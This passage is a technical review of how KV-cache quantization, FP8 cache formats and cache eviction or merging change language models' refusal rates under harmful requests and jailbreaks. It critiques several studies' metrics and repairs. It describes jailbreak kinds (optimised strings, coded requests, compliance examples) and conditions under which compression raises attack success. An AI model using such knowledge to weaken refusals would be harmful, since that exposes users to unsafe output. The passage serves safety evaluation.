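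| Qwen-2.5-7B | 33 | 15 | 54.5% | 74.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 13 | 3 | 76.9% | 64.4% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 16 | 2 | 87.5% | 98.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 3 | 70.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

Gemma's perfect score is based on three flips on the first set of prompts and one on AdvBench. When Xu and colleagues drew random sets of 20 AdvBench refusals, 95.8% of the sets for Gemma and 54.3% of those for Llama had no flips, which leaves PCR undefined. They recommend using more prompts in such cases. OLMo-2-7B, which they held out to test the method on a new model, also had no flips with the standard 20 prompts, so they used all 63.

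For a PCR below 30%, the paper recommends keeping the critical layers at 16 bits. For a PCR above 70%, it recommends giving each group of 64 channels its own scale ("Group-64"), and adding some 16-bit layers if four or more layers are very sensitive. Between 30% and 70%, it recommends combining Group-64 with one to three 16-bit layers.

Xu and colleagues didn't follow these rules themselves. They place Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and Yi-1.5-9B in the middle range, but their main results use only 16-bit layers for Qwen and Phi and only Group-64 for Llama and Yi, rather than combining the two. For Yi, an appendix suggests using more bits instead.

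The choice of prompts also matters. On AdvBench, Qwen's PCR of 74.2% falls in the top range and only two of its layers are very sensitive, so the rules call for Group-64 alone. When Xu and colleagues tried this at KV4, 88.2% of Qwen's refusals still flipped, compared with 90.3% without repair.

They report that PCR predicted the direction of the effect correctly in every model. But every PCR value they measured was above 30%, which they read as a prediction that finer scales will help, so always predicting that finer scales help would have scored just as well. PCR was a weak predictor of how much they help. When Xu and colleagues tested KIVI, which uses finer scales, at KV2 on eight models, the rank correlation between PCR and the share of flips that KIVI removed was only 0.14, where 1 would be a perfect match. DeepSeek had the second-highest PCR of the eight and gained the least.

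### The refusal-direction probe

Xu and colleagues measured how much of the KV cache's quantization error vector lay along the refusal direction. They computed the direction from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, at layer 0 of Qwen-2.5-7B and layer 3 of Mistral-7B, and produced the error by rounding the cache at that layer to 3 bits with one scale.

| Model | Length of the error | Part along the refusal direction | Share of the length |
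|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 131.7 | 7.50 | 5.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 29.2 | 0.91 | 3.1% |

They emphasise that the error along the direction is 8.2 times as large in Qwen. Most of that gap comes from Qwen's overall error, which is 4.5 times as large. The remaining factor of 1.8 arises because Qwen's error lines up more closely with the direction. Two models are too few to tie this to PCR.

The measurement is also unclear. The refusal direction came from the main activation vector, while the errors are in the keys and values, which are shorter vectors. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the main vector has 4,096 numbers and a key has 1,024. Multiplying the two requires a conversion that the paper doesn't describe. The paper also doesn't give the size of the refusal signal along the same direction, so readers can't tell whether an error of 7.50 is overwhelming or harmless.

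### Repairs and their memory cost

Xu and colleagues applied a repair to each of their nine main models, at a bit width where most of them refused less often. They measure the extra memory by the number of layers or scale factors added. The last column of the table instead gives it in bits, relative to the unrepaired cache. This calculation assumes that Group-64 stores a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit zero-point for every 64 numbers.

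| Model and cache | Repair | Flips before | Flips after | Cost, paper | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, KV4 | First 2 layers at 16 bits | 90.3% | 1.9% | 7% | 21% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, KV3 | First 15 layers at 16 bits | 43.8% | 6.9% | 47% | 203% |
| Gemma-2-9B, KV2 | Group-64 | 91.8% | 2.7% | 3% | 25% |
| Mistral-Small-24B, KV2 | Group-64 | 46.2% | 2.5% | 3% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-7B, KV3 | Group-64 | 51.6% | 7.6% | 3% | 17% |
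| Yi-1.5-9B, KV3 | Group-64 | 19.9% | 5.4% | 3% | 17% |
| Mixtral-8x7B, KV4 | Group-64 | 10.2% | 4.2% | 3% | 12.5% |
| Mistral-7B, KV4 | Group-64 | 15.2% | 7.3% | 3% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, KV4 | Group-64 | 0.8% | 0.2% | 3% | 12.5% |

The Qwen repair is the most useful. Keeping two of the model's 28 layers at 16 bits and the rest at 4 eliminates 455 of the 465 flips, and the cache averages 4.9 bits per number. Protecting more layers did not always help, though. Protecting the first three layers left 3 flips, the first four left 30, and the first five left 6. Xu and colleagues suspect a mismatch where 16-bit layers feed 4-bit ones, and they advise engineers to test several settings before choosing.

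The Phi repair makes little sense because a plain 8-bit cache (KV8) is smaller and flipped fewer refusals. The repaired cache stores 15 layers at 16 bits and 17 at 3 bits, an average of 9.1 bits per number. It flipped 6.9% of Phi's refusals, compared with 0.6% for KV8.

Llama improved from four flips to one, which could easily be chance. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that Llama had too few flips to measure a recovery. In Mistral-7B, where the damage is spread over many layers, Group-64 gave a statistically significant improvement, but none of the settings with 16-bit layers did.

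They judged these repairs by flip rates and did not report perplexity for the repaired caches. For Qwen at KV4 and Gemma at KV2, the repair may therefore have restored a working model or only produced output that WildGuard labels as refusals. The return of almost all refusals makes a working model more likely, but perplexity would have been easy to add.

KIVI, which uses separate scales for key channels, lowered the flip rate wherever flips had occurred without it. At KV4, Qwen's rate fell from 90.3% to 13.8% and Mistral-7B's from 15.2% to 9.5%. At KV2, Gemma's fell from 91.8% to 2.9% and Llama's from 58.1% to 17.6%. Llama's drop amounts to almost 200 refusals, so it is much better evidence for that model than the Group-64 result. Six of the eight models still lost at least 17% of their refusals at KV2.

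The total rounding error barely changed in most of these tests. In Qwen at KV4, the mean squared error rose from 0.593 to 0.785 even though 85% of the flips disappeared. The location of the error matters more than its size, which supports the theory that outliers cause harm by making the rounding of ordinary channels too coarse. Separate scales would leave large errors in the outlier channels, which dominate the total, and small errors in the rest.

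KIVI itself should do better than this on short requests because it keeps up to 128 recent tokens at 16 bits. Rotating the keys and values before rounding also helped at KV2 in Mistral-7B (from 80.2% to 47.3%) and Llama (from 58.1% to 42.1%). Rotation led to complete recovery in Gemma but a worse result in Qwen.

Xu and colleagues also tried adding a system prompt telling the model to refuse harmful requests. At KV4, the prompt cut Mistral-7B's flip rate from 15.2% to 0.6%, a larger reduction than Group-64 gave, and needed extra memory for only a few tokens. At KV3, it cut DeepSeek's rate from 51.6% to 11.1%. The prompt also made the 16-bit model refuse more often. Mistral's rates are consistent with a baseline of 512 refusals with the prompt and 328 without it, so the two flip rates are calculated over different sets of requests. At KV2, the prompt raised flip rates in Qwen, Llama, DeepSeek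 and Gemma by 6 to 16 percentage points.

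## Tests of FP8 in serving software

Xu and colleagues simulated most of their 8-bit caches with integers, which have evenly spaced steps. Software that serves a model to many users at once commonly offers FP8 instead, a pair of 8-bit floating-point formats with uneven steps. Two studies counted lost refusals in a real server with an FP8 cache. Xu and colleagues write that a standard FP8 setting "silently destroys safety", while Kadadekar (2026), in *Technical Report 145*, calls his result a null. Their counts differ much less. With the more precise FP8 format, each study found that a Qwen model refused 6 fewer of 100 AdvBench requests.

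### E4M3 and E5M2

A floating-point number consists of a sign, a power of two and a fraction. E4M3 has 4 bits for the exponent, which selects the power of two, and 3 bits for the fraction, while E5M2 has 5 bits for the exponent and 2 for the fraction.

E4M3 has three fraction bits, which give eight evenly spaced values from each power of two up to the next. Between 8 and 16, for example, these are the whole numbers from 8 to 15. E5M2 has two fraction bits, which give only four values. Rounding is off by at most half a step, which is up to about 6% of the number in E4M3 and 12.5% in E5M2. E5M2 covers a wider range, with a largest value of 57,344 compared with 448 in E4M3.

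The table shows the rounding of three numbers from a group whose largest value is 14. The 8-bit integer format (INT8) uses one symmetric scale for the group, so its step is 14/127, or about 0.11.

| Original | E4M3 | E5M2 | INT8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.2 | 11 (1.8% off) | 12 (7.1% off) | 11.24 (0.4% off) |
| 0.35 | 0.344 (1.8% off) | 0.375 (7.1% off) | 0.331 (5.5% off) |
| 0.05 | 0.0508 (1.6% off) | 0.0469 (6.3% off) | 0 (lost) |

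INT8 is the most accurate for the large number but rounds the smallest one to zero. FP8 has roughly the same percentage error at every size, so an outlier can't cause the smaller values around it to be rounded to zero.

FP8 represents large values coarsely. Near 14, neighbouring values are 1 apart in E4M3, about the same spacing as on a 5-bit integer grid, and 2 apart in E5M2, exactly the spacing of a symmetric 4-bit grid. Xu and colleagues put the effective precision of E5M2 at 3 to 4 bits, which is fair for the largest values in a group but far too low for the small ones. If a channel's values stay between 38 and 40, both formats round them all to 40, and the channel loses all its variation. INT8 with a range of ±40 would still have about six levels in that interval.

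The typical error, averaged over numbers of all sizes, is about 2.7% of a value in E4M3 and 5.3% in E5M2. For INT8 with one scale per tensor, the typical error in LLaMA2-7B is about 21% of the standard deviation for activations and 3% for the KV cache. E4M3 should therefore be a large improvement for activations and make little difference for the cache. E4M3 could be worse than INT8 in a model whose keys have strong outliers.

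### How servers switch on an FP8 cache

vLLM is a widely used open-source server for language models. Its operators turn on an FP8 cache with one option, `--kv-cache-dtype fp8`. The default is "auto", which keeps the cache in the model's own number format, so a 16-bit model gets a 16-bit cache unless someone changes the setting. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, documents "fp8" as another name for E4M3 in its guide to vLLM on its own chips. To get E5M2, a vLLM operator has to ask for `fp8_e5m2`. The name has not always meant the same thing. nm-vllm's *FP8 E5M2 KV Cache*, the manual of an older variant of vLLM, describes the same "fp8" option under a heading that names E5M2.

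Operators can set the scales in three ways, according to vLLM's *Quantized KV Cache*:

- With no calibration, every scale is 1.0. The server stores each key and value as the nearest FP8 number and clips anything beyond the format's range.
- With a second option, the server estimates the scales from one batch of random tokens while it starts up.
- With a separate tool, the operator calibrates the scales on sample text and saves them with the model. The manual recommends this method, and its example uses 512 chat conversations.

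SGLang loads one scale per tensor from the model's files or a separate file. NVIDIA's *FP8 KV Cache*, for the company's small onboard computers, requires calibration data.

Calibration should matter less for FP8 than for integers. Doubling or halving the scale shifts every number by one power of two, which leaves its percentage error unchanged because E4M3 still has only three fraction bits. The scale does matter at the ends of the range, where E4M3 clips values above 448 and where its steps stop shrinking, below about 0.016.

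On some NVIDIA processors, the same option also makes vLLM round the queries to FP8 and compute attention in FP8. Kübler, Kurtić and colleagues, in *The State of FP8 KV-Cache and Attention Quantization in vLLM*, found that Hopper, a generation of NVIDIA data-centre processors, lost precision when it added up very long sums this way. On a test of finding a fact hidden in a 128,000-token text, accuracy was 91% with a 16-bit cache, 13% with FP8, and 89% with FP8 after a fix. Both refusal tests ran on consumer processors of other generations and on much shorter texts, so this fault can't explain their results. For the same reason, the tests couldn't have detected the fault, which would have affected anyone using this option on Hopper with an older version of vLLM.

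Kübler and colleagues say the FP8 cache is now ready to be the default starting point for many long-context deployments. They used the E4M3 format with all scales set to 1.0. On a long-context test of up to 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.3-70B with the FP8 cache kept 97% to 98% of its 16-bit score. On reasoning tests, two Qwen models lost at most one or two points. Kimi-K2.5 scored slightly but consistently lower with the FP8 cache, and they advise calibration in such cases. They did not measure refusals.

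They also advise keeping the cache at 16 bits for contexts shorter than about 7,000 tokens, where Llama-3.1-8B generated text no faster with FP8. Both refusal tests in vLLM used contexts within that range, with at most about 2,000 tokens of padding before a request.

### Qwen-2.5-7B in vLLM

Xu and colleagues ran Qwen-2.5-7B in vLLM 0.13.0 on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, with 100 AdvBench requests. The model refused 99 of them with a 16-bit cache, 93 with E4M3 and 69 with E5M2. Of the 99 refusals with the 16-bit cache, 7 flipped with E4M3, a conditional flip rate of 7.1% (95% interval 3.5% to 13.9%), and 30 flipped with E5M2, a rate of 30.3% (22.1% to 40.0%).

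The "standard deployment setting" in the paper's claim is E5M2, but vLLM's "fp8" option now selects a different format. The relevant figure for the usual setting is 7.1%, still far above the 0.2% the paper reports for a simulated 8-bit integer cache.

They blame the short fraction, and the comparison of the two formats supports this. E5M2 has 128 times the range of E4M3, so it would have done better if the server had mainly been clipping large keys, but it lost four times as many refusals. A test on an AMD processor, where each channel had its own scale, also suggests that the scales were not the cause. Qwen lost 3 of its 19 refusals with an FP8 cache and 1 with an INT8 cache, and the mean squared error was 0.029 with FP8 and 0.016 with INT8. With so few requests, the difference in refusals could be chance, but the difference in error is what large values in FP8 would produce.

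Qwen-2.5-7B also has almost no margin for further precision loss at 8 bits. Its instruction following had already declined with a simulated 8-bit cache, and at 7 bits it passed only 31.1% of the IFEval prompts, less than half its 16-bit rate. A format slightly coarser than INT8 for the largest keys could sharply degrade instruction following in such a model.

Xu and colleagues report only refusals for the vLLM runs, not perplexity or accuracy, so it is unclear whether an ordinary quality check would have caught the failure. They also don't state how they set the scales, and they tested no other model in vLLM.

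### Kadadekar's null result

Kadadekar used a later version, vLLM 0.19.1, on a laptop with an RTX 4080. He tested Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B with 16-bit weights and greedy decoding. Each model received the same 1,003 prompts with a 16-bit cache and with an E4M3 cache. Of these prompts, 518 test safety and 485 test general ability.

The main comparison used McNemar's test to check whether labels changed in one direction more often than chance would explain.

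| Model | Safe to unsafe | Unsafe to safe | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 17 | 16 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18 | 14 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45 | 35 | 0.31 |

None of the three is significant. Across the models, the odds of an unsafe outcome were 1.05 times as high with E4M3 (95% interval 0.90 to 1.23), which is compatible with no effect.

The study has 24,054 records in total, but only 6,018 of them belong to this comparison. The rest come from follow-up experiments on the two Llama models:

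- *Longer prompts.* Kadadekar put 256 to 2,048 tokens of harmless text before each request. The gap between the caches did not grow with length. Llama-3.2-1B's safety score at 16 bits fell from 45.6% to 33.2% as the padding grew, a much larger change than FP8 made at any length.
- *Batches.* He sent one, four or eight requests at a time, and the effect of FP8 stayed the same.
- *Conversations.* He placed a harmful request after four harmless turns, in 100 conversations per setting. Llama-3.2-1B was safe in 97 with a 16-bit cache and 93 with FP8 (p = 0.22). Llama-3.2-3B gave the same outcome in every conversation.

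This is decent evidence that an E4M3 cache has little effect on safety in Llama models of this size. None of the follow-ups included Qwen, the only model with a visible loss.

### Where the null is weak

A non-significant test doesn't prove that two settings are equivalent, so Kadadekar also ran 22 equivalence tests, which check whether the data can rule out a change of more than 3 percentage points in either direction. Only 9 passed. The safety scores of both Llama models passed, with drops of 0.4 and 0.6 points. Qwen2.5-1.5B's safety score failed, with a drop of 3.1 points and a 95% interval from a 6.4-point loss to a 0.3-point gain. Seventeen of the 22 tests passed when the limit was 5 points.

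He describes every comparison as having enough statistical power, but by his own figures the smallest detectable effects were 3.4 to 8.4 points, all larger than the 3 points he set as the threshold for a difference that matters. The study could therefore have missed a loss that he would consider important.

The 3.1 points are also an average over different tasks. Of the 518 safety prompts, 198 test social bias and 50 test common falsehoods, so almost half don't test refusal. Another 120 are jailbreaks that put many examples of compliance before the request, and Qwen refused only 57.5% of them even at 16 bits. The remaining 150 are direct harmful requests, 100 from AdvBench and 50 from the similar JailbreakBench.

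On the direct requests, Qwen stopped refusing 6 from AdvBench and 7 from JailbreakBench, and it did not start refusing any others. Its refusal rate fell from 98% to 92% on AdvBench and from 74% to 60% on JailbreakBench. If flips in either direction were equally likely, the probability of all 13 going the same way would be about 0.0002.

That calculation singles out two tasks after the results were known. The jailbreak prompts also test refusal, and on those Qwen lost 15 refusals and gained 17. Across all three tasks, it lost 28 refusals and gained 17, and p is about 0.14. Still, a drop is easiest to interpret on direct requests, which are also what Xu and colleagues tested. Kadadekar says the most useful next step is a paired test of 1,000 such requests on Qwen, and he recommends a 16-bit cache for small Qwen 2.5 models until someone has run one.

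Qwen's score on the general ability questions also fell, by 6.8 points (p = 0.0018), and its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 74.0% to 61.5%. Kadadekar suggests that one significant result in six tests might be chance, but the probability of getting at least one p-value this small by chance in six tests is only about 1%.

The drop in ability makes an unnoticed loss of refusals less likely in this model. Ability fell more than the safety score, and an operator who ran a routine capability test before and after the change would have seen the drop.

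### What the two tests agree on

These are the AdvBench results with an E4M3 cache in vLLM, with 100 requests per model:

| Study | Model | Refused, 16 bits | Refused, E4M3 | Refusals lost | Refusals gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-7B | 99 | 93 | 7 | 1 |
| Kadadekar | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98 | 92 | 6 | 0 |
| Kadadekar | Llama-3.2-1B | 65 | 69 | 1 | 5 |
| Kadadekar | Llama-3.2-3B | 79 | 76 | 3 | 0 |

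The two Qwen rows are nearly identical, although one model is almost five times the size of the other and the studies used different vLLM versions, processors and methods of labelling answers. Much of the disagreement between the studies comes from which results each one emphasizes. Xu and colleagues lead with E5M2, which Kadadekar did not test, and Kadadekar leads with an average in which direct requests make up less than a third of the prompts.

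Model family seems to explain most of the remaining difference. Xu and colleagues' simulated 8-bit cache barely affected Llama-3.1-8B, and Kadadekar's Llama models also did well. But family can't explain all of it, because Qwen-2.5-72B kept all its AdvBench refusals with a simulated 8-bit cache. Unusually large keys in the early layers may set the two smaller Qwen models apart, but nobody has measured the keys in the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

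The scales probably contribute little. Neither study mentions calibration, so both most likely ran with every scale at 1.0. vLLM described the same choices in version 0.17.0, which came out between the two versions tested.

The processors could matter more. vLLM's *KV Cache Quantization*, an earlier guide, lists FP8 computation only for NVIDIA's Ada Lovelace and Hopper generations. Kadadekar's laptop card is an Ada Lovelace model, but Xu and colleagues' RTX 3090 is older. Their server may therefore have converted the cache back to 16 bits before computing attention, while Kadadekar's may have computed part of it in FP8. If so, the two runs tested different things under the same option, and their similar Qwen results would suggest that storing the cache in FP8 causes most of the damage.

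The labels are a weaker point of Kadadekar's study. His main results rely on a search for refusal phrases, which agreed with a judge model on 75.4% of all safety answers and on 90.3% of answers to AdvBench requests. Random labelling errors would add flips in both directions and hide a small effect, but they are unlikely to produce 13 flips in one direction. A consistent change in wording could produce them, if Qwen still refused with FP8 but used phrases that the search doesn't recognise. Reading the 13 answers would show whether this happened.

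The phrase search may also be why Llama-3.2-1B appears to refuse only 65% of AdvBench requests at 16 bits. In Kadadekar's earlier weight tests, which used a broader mix of prompts and different software, the same kind of search gave this model a refusal rate of 93.6%. A lower refusal rate at 16 bits leaves less room for quantization to reduce it.

The FP8 cache looks worse than 8-bit weights in one model and about the same in the others. In Kadadekar's earlier tests, 8-bit weights changed the refusal rates of four small models by at most 2.6 points. On the 150 direct requests, an E4M3 cache cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's refusals from 135 to 122, or 8.7 points, while Llama-3.2-3B's total didn't change and Llama-3.2-1B refused 6 more. The two sets of tests used different prompts and software, so the comparison is rough.

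### FP8 weights and activations

Kurtić and colleagues found FP8 weights and activations almost lossless on accuracy tests but did not count refusals. Kübler and colleagues, who also measured only accuracy, combined FP8 weights and activations with an FP8 cache. Adding the cache lowered Qwen3.5-27B's scores on reasoning tests, for example, by at most 0.7 points.

Al Hakim and colleagues come closest to a safety test of FP8, because they included it among the five methods they compared for fairness and safety. Their general conclusion about dynamic and static scales doesn't include the share of a 16-bit model's refusals that turn into compliance when its weights and activations are converted to FP8, which an operator would want to know.

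E4M3 rounding has a typical error of 2.7%, about half the size of the 5% activation noise that raised Llama-3-8B's attack success rate by 3.5 points in Liu and colleagues' experiment. As a rough estimate, E4M3 rounding should therefore raise the rate by less, provided that large activations don't carry the refusal signal. This still needs testing, because an FP8 model also has rounded weights and rounding error differs from random noise.

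Some models can't be compared before and after conversion to FP8. DeepSeek trained its V3 model largely in FP8 and released the weights in that format, as it did with the R1 model built on it. No more precise original exists, so a conditional flip rate for the weights is undefined. A safety test of the released model already includes any effect of the FP8 weights on its refusals. Training in FP8 may also help preserve refusals, because the model learns to refuse with the rounding errors present, much as QuadA trains a model with noise in its activations.

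The cache format is a separate choice even for these models. SGLang's manual shows how to enable an FP8 cache, in either E4M3 or E5M2, for DeepSeek-R1. For a version of R1 with 4-bit weights, it shows how to enable a 4-bit floating-point cache with one fraction bit. A paired test could compare refusals from the same released weights with a 16-bit cache and with each of these formats. Going by Qwen-2.5-7B, it makes sense to test the formats with the fewest fraction bits first.

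## Experiments that drop or merge KV-cache entries

Rounding shrinks the KV cache by storing every token's key and value less precisely, while eviction and merging shrink it by storing fewer entries. *Eviction* deletes the entries of tokens that seem unimportant, and *merging* adds their contents to the entries that stay. Eviction may therefore remove the words that made a request harmful, whereas rounding keeps an approximate entry for every token.

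Safety tests of these methods gave mixed results. Several kinds of jailbreak (prompts written to get past a model's refusals) failed more often with a smaller cache, partly because the model had lost track of the request. Merging led LLaMA-2-7B to answer harmful requests it had always refused. The largest reported increases in harmful answers from dropping entries were measured by searching responses for refusal phrases, which is unreliable when tokens are missing.

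### How eviction and merging work

Agrawal and Mayer, in *Benchmarking KV-Cache Optimizations across Task Quality and System Performance for Long-Context Serving*, describe the main methods, including SnapKV, an eviction method that trims the cache once the model has read the prompt. SnapKV measures the attention from the last few dozen tokens to each earlier token, smooths these scores over neighbouring tokens, and keeps the highest-scoring tokens plus the most recent ones.

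CaM, a merging method, starts from the fact that attention outputs a weighted sum of the stored values. If a_k and a_j are the attention weights of a deleted token k and a retained token j, this change leaves the sum exactly the same:

new V_j = V_j + (a_k / a_j) × V_k

If the attention weights on tokens k and j are 0.1 and 0.2, the software adds half of V_k to V_j. But the next token's attention weights will be different and can't be known in advance, so CaM splits V_k evenly among several nearby tokens instead. It also merges only some tokens, chosen at random with a probability that rises with the attention they have received, and deletes the rest.

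Keeping a quarter of the tokens at 16 bits takes about as much memory as keeping all of them at 4 bits. On ordinary tasks, rounding usually does less harm than dropping tokens. *More Tokens, Lower Precision* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama-3-8B with SnapKV on finding a fact hidden in a long text. The model scored 97.2 with 512 tokens at 4 bits and 83.7 with 128 tokens at 16 bits. The advantage ended at 2 bits, where the model scored 66.3 with 512 tokens.

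Agrawal and Mayer compared the methods on Llama-3.1-8B. On news summaries, the full cache scored 27.15, a 4-bit cache 26.95, SnapKV 23.04 and CaM 17.56. SnapKV and CaM beat the full cache on some question-answering tests, but CaM hardly compressed the cache on the only one of those tests where Agrawal and Mayer measured cache size. Neither study tested refusals.

Eviction also works poorly with serving software, and NVIDIA's *KV Cache Compression and Its Infra Problems* gives two reasons. Most eviction methods need past attention scores, which the standard fast attention code never writes to the processor's memory. Servers also free cache memory only in whole, empty blocks, but eviction leaves a few tokens in almost every block. Operators can turn on an FP8 cache with one option, so these results are further from everyday deployment than those for rounding.

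### Jailbreaks that fail with a smaller cache

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Efficiency Meets Safety*, tested four chat models with 50 AdvBench requests and four broad kinds of jailbreak: automatically optimised strings, requests rewritten as part of another task, requests in code, and examples of compliance placed before the request. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a success.

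The table compares the attack success rate (ASR) of one kind of coded request under SnapKV, CaM and KVQuant, a method that rounds the cache but stores outliers separately. The three compressed caches are roughly similar in size because SnapKV and CaM kept 30% of the entries and KVQuant used 4 bits per value.

| Model | Full cache | SnapKV | CaM | KVQuant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 42% | 42% | 4% | 40% |
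| Vicuna-7B | 82% | 42% | 2% | 86% |
| Mistral-7B | 54% | 14% | 32% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 56% | 52% | 6% |

Optimised strings also worked less often with a 128-token SnapKV cache, which cut ASR from 54% to 32% on LLaMA-2 and from 86% to 80% on Vicuna. For rewritten requests, a 32-token SnapKV cache cut Mistral's ASR from 90% to 30%, but with a 512-token cache it was still 90%. Some of the figures need checking, since LLaMA-2's full-cache ASR on rewritten requests is given as 27%, which is not a possible share of 50 requests.

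Ma and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to what SnapKV deletes. Many jailbreaks work by drawing the model's attention away from the harmful words. SnapKV keeps the tokens with the most attention, so it deletes those words, and the model can no longer attend to the request. Their evidence is an attention map and a two-dimensional plot in which harmful requests lie among harmless ones after eviction. Counting how often SnapKV deleted the harmful words would test the explanation more directly. LLaMA-2's unchanged 42% in the table suggests that the explanation doesn't always apply.

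Optimised strings can also fail because the attacker tunes them against a model with a full cache, and deleting tokens changes the model's behaviour abruptly. In one example, the tuning seemed to have succeeded, but the model with SnapKV still refused. This protection depends on the attacker not knowing how the server compresses its cache.

A jailbreak can fail without the model refusing. The judge's instructions give the lowest grade to both refusals and irrelevant answers, so a model that answers off-topic because it has lost the request counts as safe. A coded request is also harder to work out when most of its tokens are missing. Ma and colleagues tested ordinary ability with 1,024 cached tokens, so their results don't show how much ability was left at 32.

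### Merging and LLaMA-2's refusals

Examples of compliance placed before the request gave a different result. These are the ASRs for caches of 128 to 1,024 tokens (SnapKV and CaM) and for 4 and 8 bits (KVQuant):

| Model | Full cache | SnapKV | KVQuant | CaM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20–34% |
| Vicuna-7B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 52–74% |
| Mistral-7B | 80% | 84–88% | 84–86% | 80–88% |
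| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 2–4% | 2% | 2–4% |

Only merging raised ASR by much, and only in LLaMA-2 and Vicuna, which share a base model. The increase came from merging in the first layers. Merging in layer 0 alone raised LLaMA-2's ASR to 6%, and merging in layers 0 and 1 raised it to 34%, as much as merging in every layer did.

In LLaMA-2's early layers, CaM merged the values of many tokens into a few retained ones. Ma and colleagues found that attention then became too concentrated in the early layers and too diffuse in the later ones. They also found that, with CaM, the activations for harmful requests aligned less with the refusal direction and overlapped with those for harmless requests. Mistral's merges were more selective, and its attention stayed stable.

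However, merging also badly damaged LLaMA-2's performance on ordinary tasks. With 1,024 cached tokens, its score fell from 20.18 to 0.88 on questions about scientific papers and from 25.39 to 3.39 on summaries of government reports. An operator would notice such large drops at once. The model could still write answers that the judge graded as fully harmful, perhaps because the jailbreak prompts were shorter than the documents and lost fewer tokens.

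*Safe-CAM*, the fix that Ma and colleagues propose, makes each attention head less likely to merge the more it has already merged:

merge probability = original probability / (1 + 0.1 × merges so far)

The merge probability halves after 10 merges and falls to a tenth of its original value after 90. This reduction mostly affects the early layers, where merging was heaviest. Ma and colleagues report that with Safe-CAM, LLaMA-2's attack success rate returned to 0% and its score on the scientific papers recovered to 18.92. They don't report an attack success rate for Vicuna.

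Safe-CAM uses the same amount of memory as CaM, so it has to evict the tokens it doesn't merge. This makes it closer to plain eviction than CaM is, and SnapKV, an eviction method, had already kept LLaMA-2's ASR at 0% at every cache size. Ma and colleagues didn't compare Safe-CAM with SnapKV on the ordinary tasks, so it is unclear whether the remaining merges have any benefit over eviction.

### Higher attack success with FastKV

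*AnchorKV* (Ni and Lao, 2026) reports the most striking increase in attack success rate (ASR) under eviction. The experiment used FastKV, which processes every token in the layers up to a chosen one and passes only a fraction of the tokens to later layers. Keeping 25% of the tokens in Llama-3.1-8B raised ASR from 44.0% to 50.6% when Llama itself wrote the jailbreaks, and from 29.9% to 63.2% when Mistral-NeMo wrote them. These figures are averages over ten random seeds.

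Ni and Lao's explanation starts like that of Ma and colleagues but has the opposite outcome. The jailbreak's wording attracts attention, so FastKV deletes the harmful words. The later layers then have too little evidence of harm to trigger a refusal, and the model complies. They call this *refusal-evidence dilution*. They also describe a reverse failure, in which the deleted tokens are the content of the request and the model responds with stock safety text unrelated to the question.

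The two accounts can both be right, because a model may retain enough of a request to answer it but too little to recognise it as harmful. The timing of the deletion could matter too. SnapKV trims the cache after the model has read the whole prompt, so every token can still influence the first word of the answer. FastKV's later layers never process the deleted tokens, so the deletion can affect that first word, where safety training has much of its effect.

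But Ni and Lao counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, show how inaccurate this method can be. They put 2,048 tokens of harmless filler before each of 200 harmful requests and deleted everything from the cache except the first four tokens and the last 30%. They then scored the same answers both by searching for refusal phrases and with the HarmBench classifier.

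| Model and method | Refusals by phrase search | Refusals by classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, eviction | 98.0% → 80.5% | 99.0% → 99.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, eviction, 4-bit weights | 99.0% → 87.5% | 99.5% → 97.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, eviction, 4-bit weights | 96.0% → 39.0% | 100% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, SnapKV | 98.0% → 98.0% | 99.0% → 99.5% |

A person read the 56 answers on which the phrase search and the classifier disagreed, and agreed with the classifier on 53. Most of these answers declined to help without using a standard phrase. In Llama-3.2-3B, the phrase search measured a loss of 57 points where the classifier measured none. That gap is larger than the whole rise Ni and Lao measured. Their result may still be partly real, but it needs to be checked by a second judge.

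Eviction lowered Qwen2.5-3B's refusal rate, as measured by the classifier, from 97.0% to 92.5% on a harder set of requests from HarmBench. The test was also mild, because the harmful request came at the end of the prompt, inside the 30% that eviction always kept, so eviction never deleted the words a model needs to recognise harm.

### AnchorKV's retention penalty

Ni and Lao's repair, AnchorKV, changes which tokens FastKV keeps. They averaged the keys at layer 15 over 312 harmful requests and over harmless paraphrases of them, and subtracted one average from the other. The resulting direction separated new harmful and harmless requests almost perfectly. (A randomly chosen harmful request scored above a randomly chosen harmless one 99.6% of the time.) Each token's score is then

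score = a − λ × (average a) × max(h − θ, 0)

Here a is the importance that FastKV assigns to the token, h is how far its key points in the harmful direction, θ is a threshold of about −0.99, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A token with h = −0.5 and 1.2 times the average importance drops to 0.71 times the average at λ = 1 and −3.7 times at λ = 10. The first four tokens and the most important 30% are exempt from the penalty.

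| λ | ASR | Average score on 16 long-text tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain FastKV) | 68% | 47.64 |
| 1 | 15% | 47.48 |
| 10 | 13% | 46.57 |
| 100 | 55% | 44.81 |
| 300 | 78% | 43.68 |

The model scored 49.23 on the same tasks with a full cache, so at λ = 10 the penalty lowers the score less than the compression itself does. Ni and Lao attribute the rebound at high λ to the penalty removing too much of the prompt's content.

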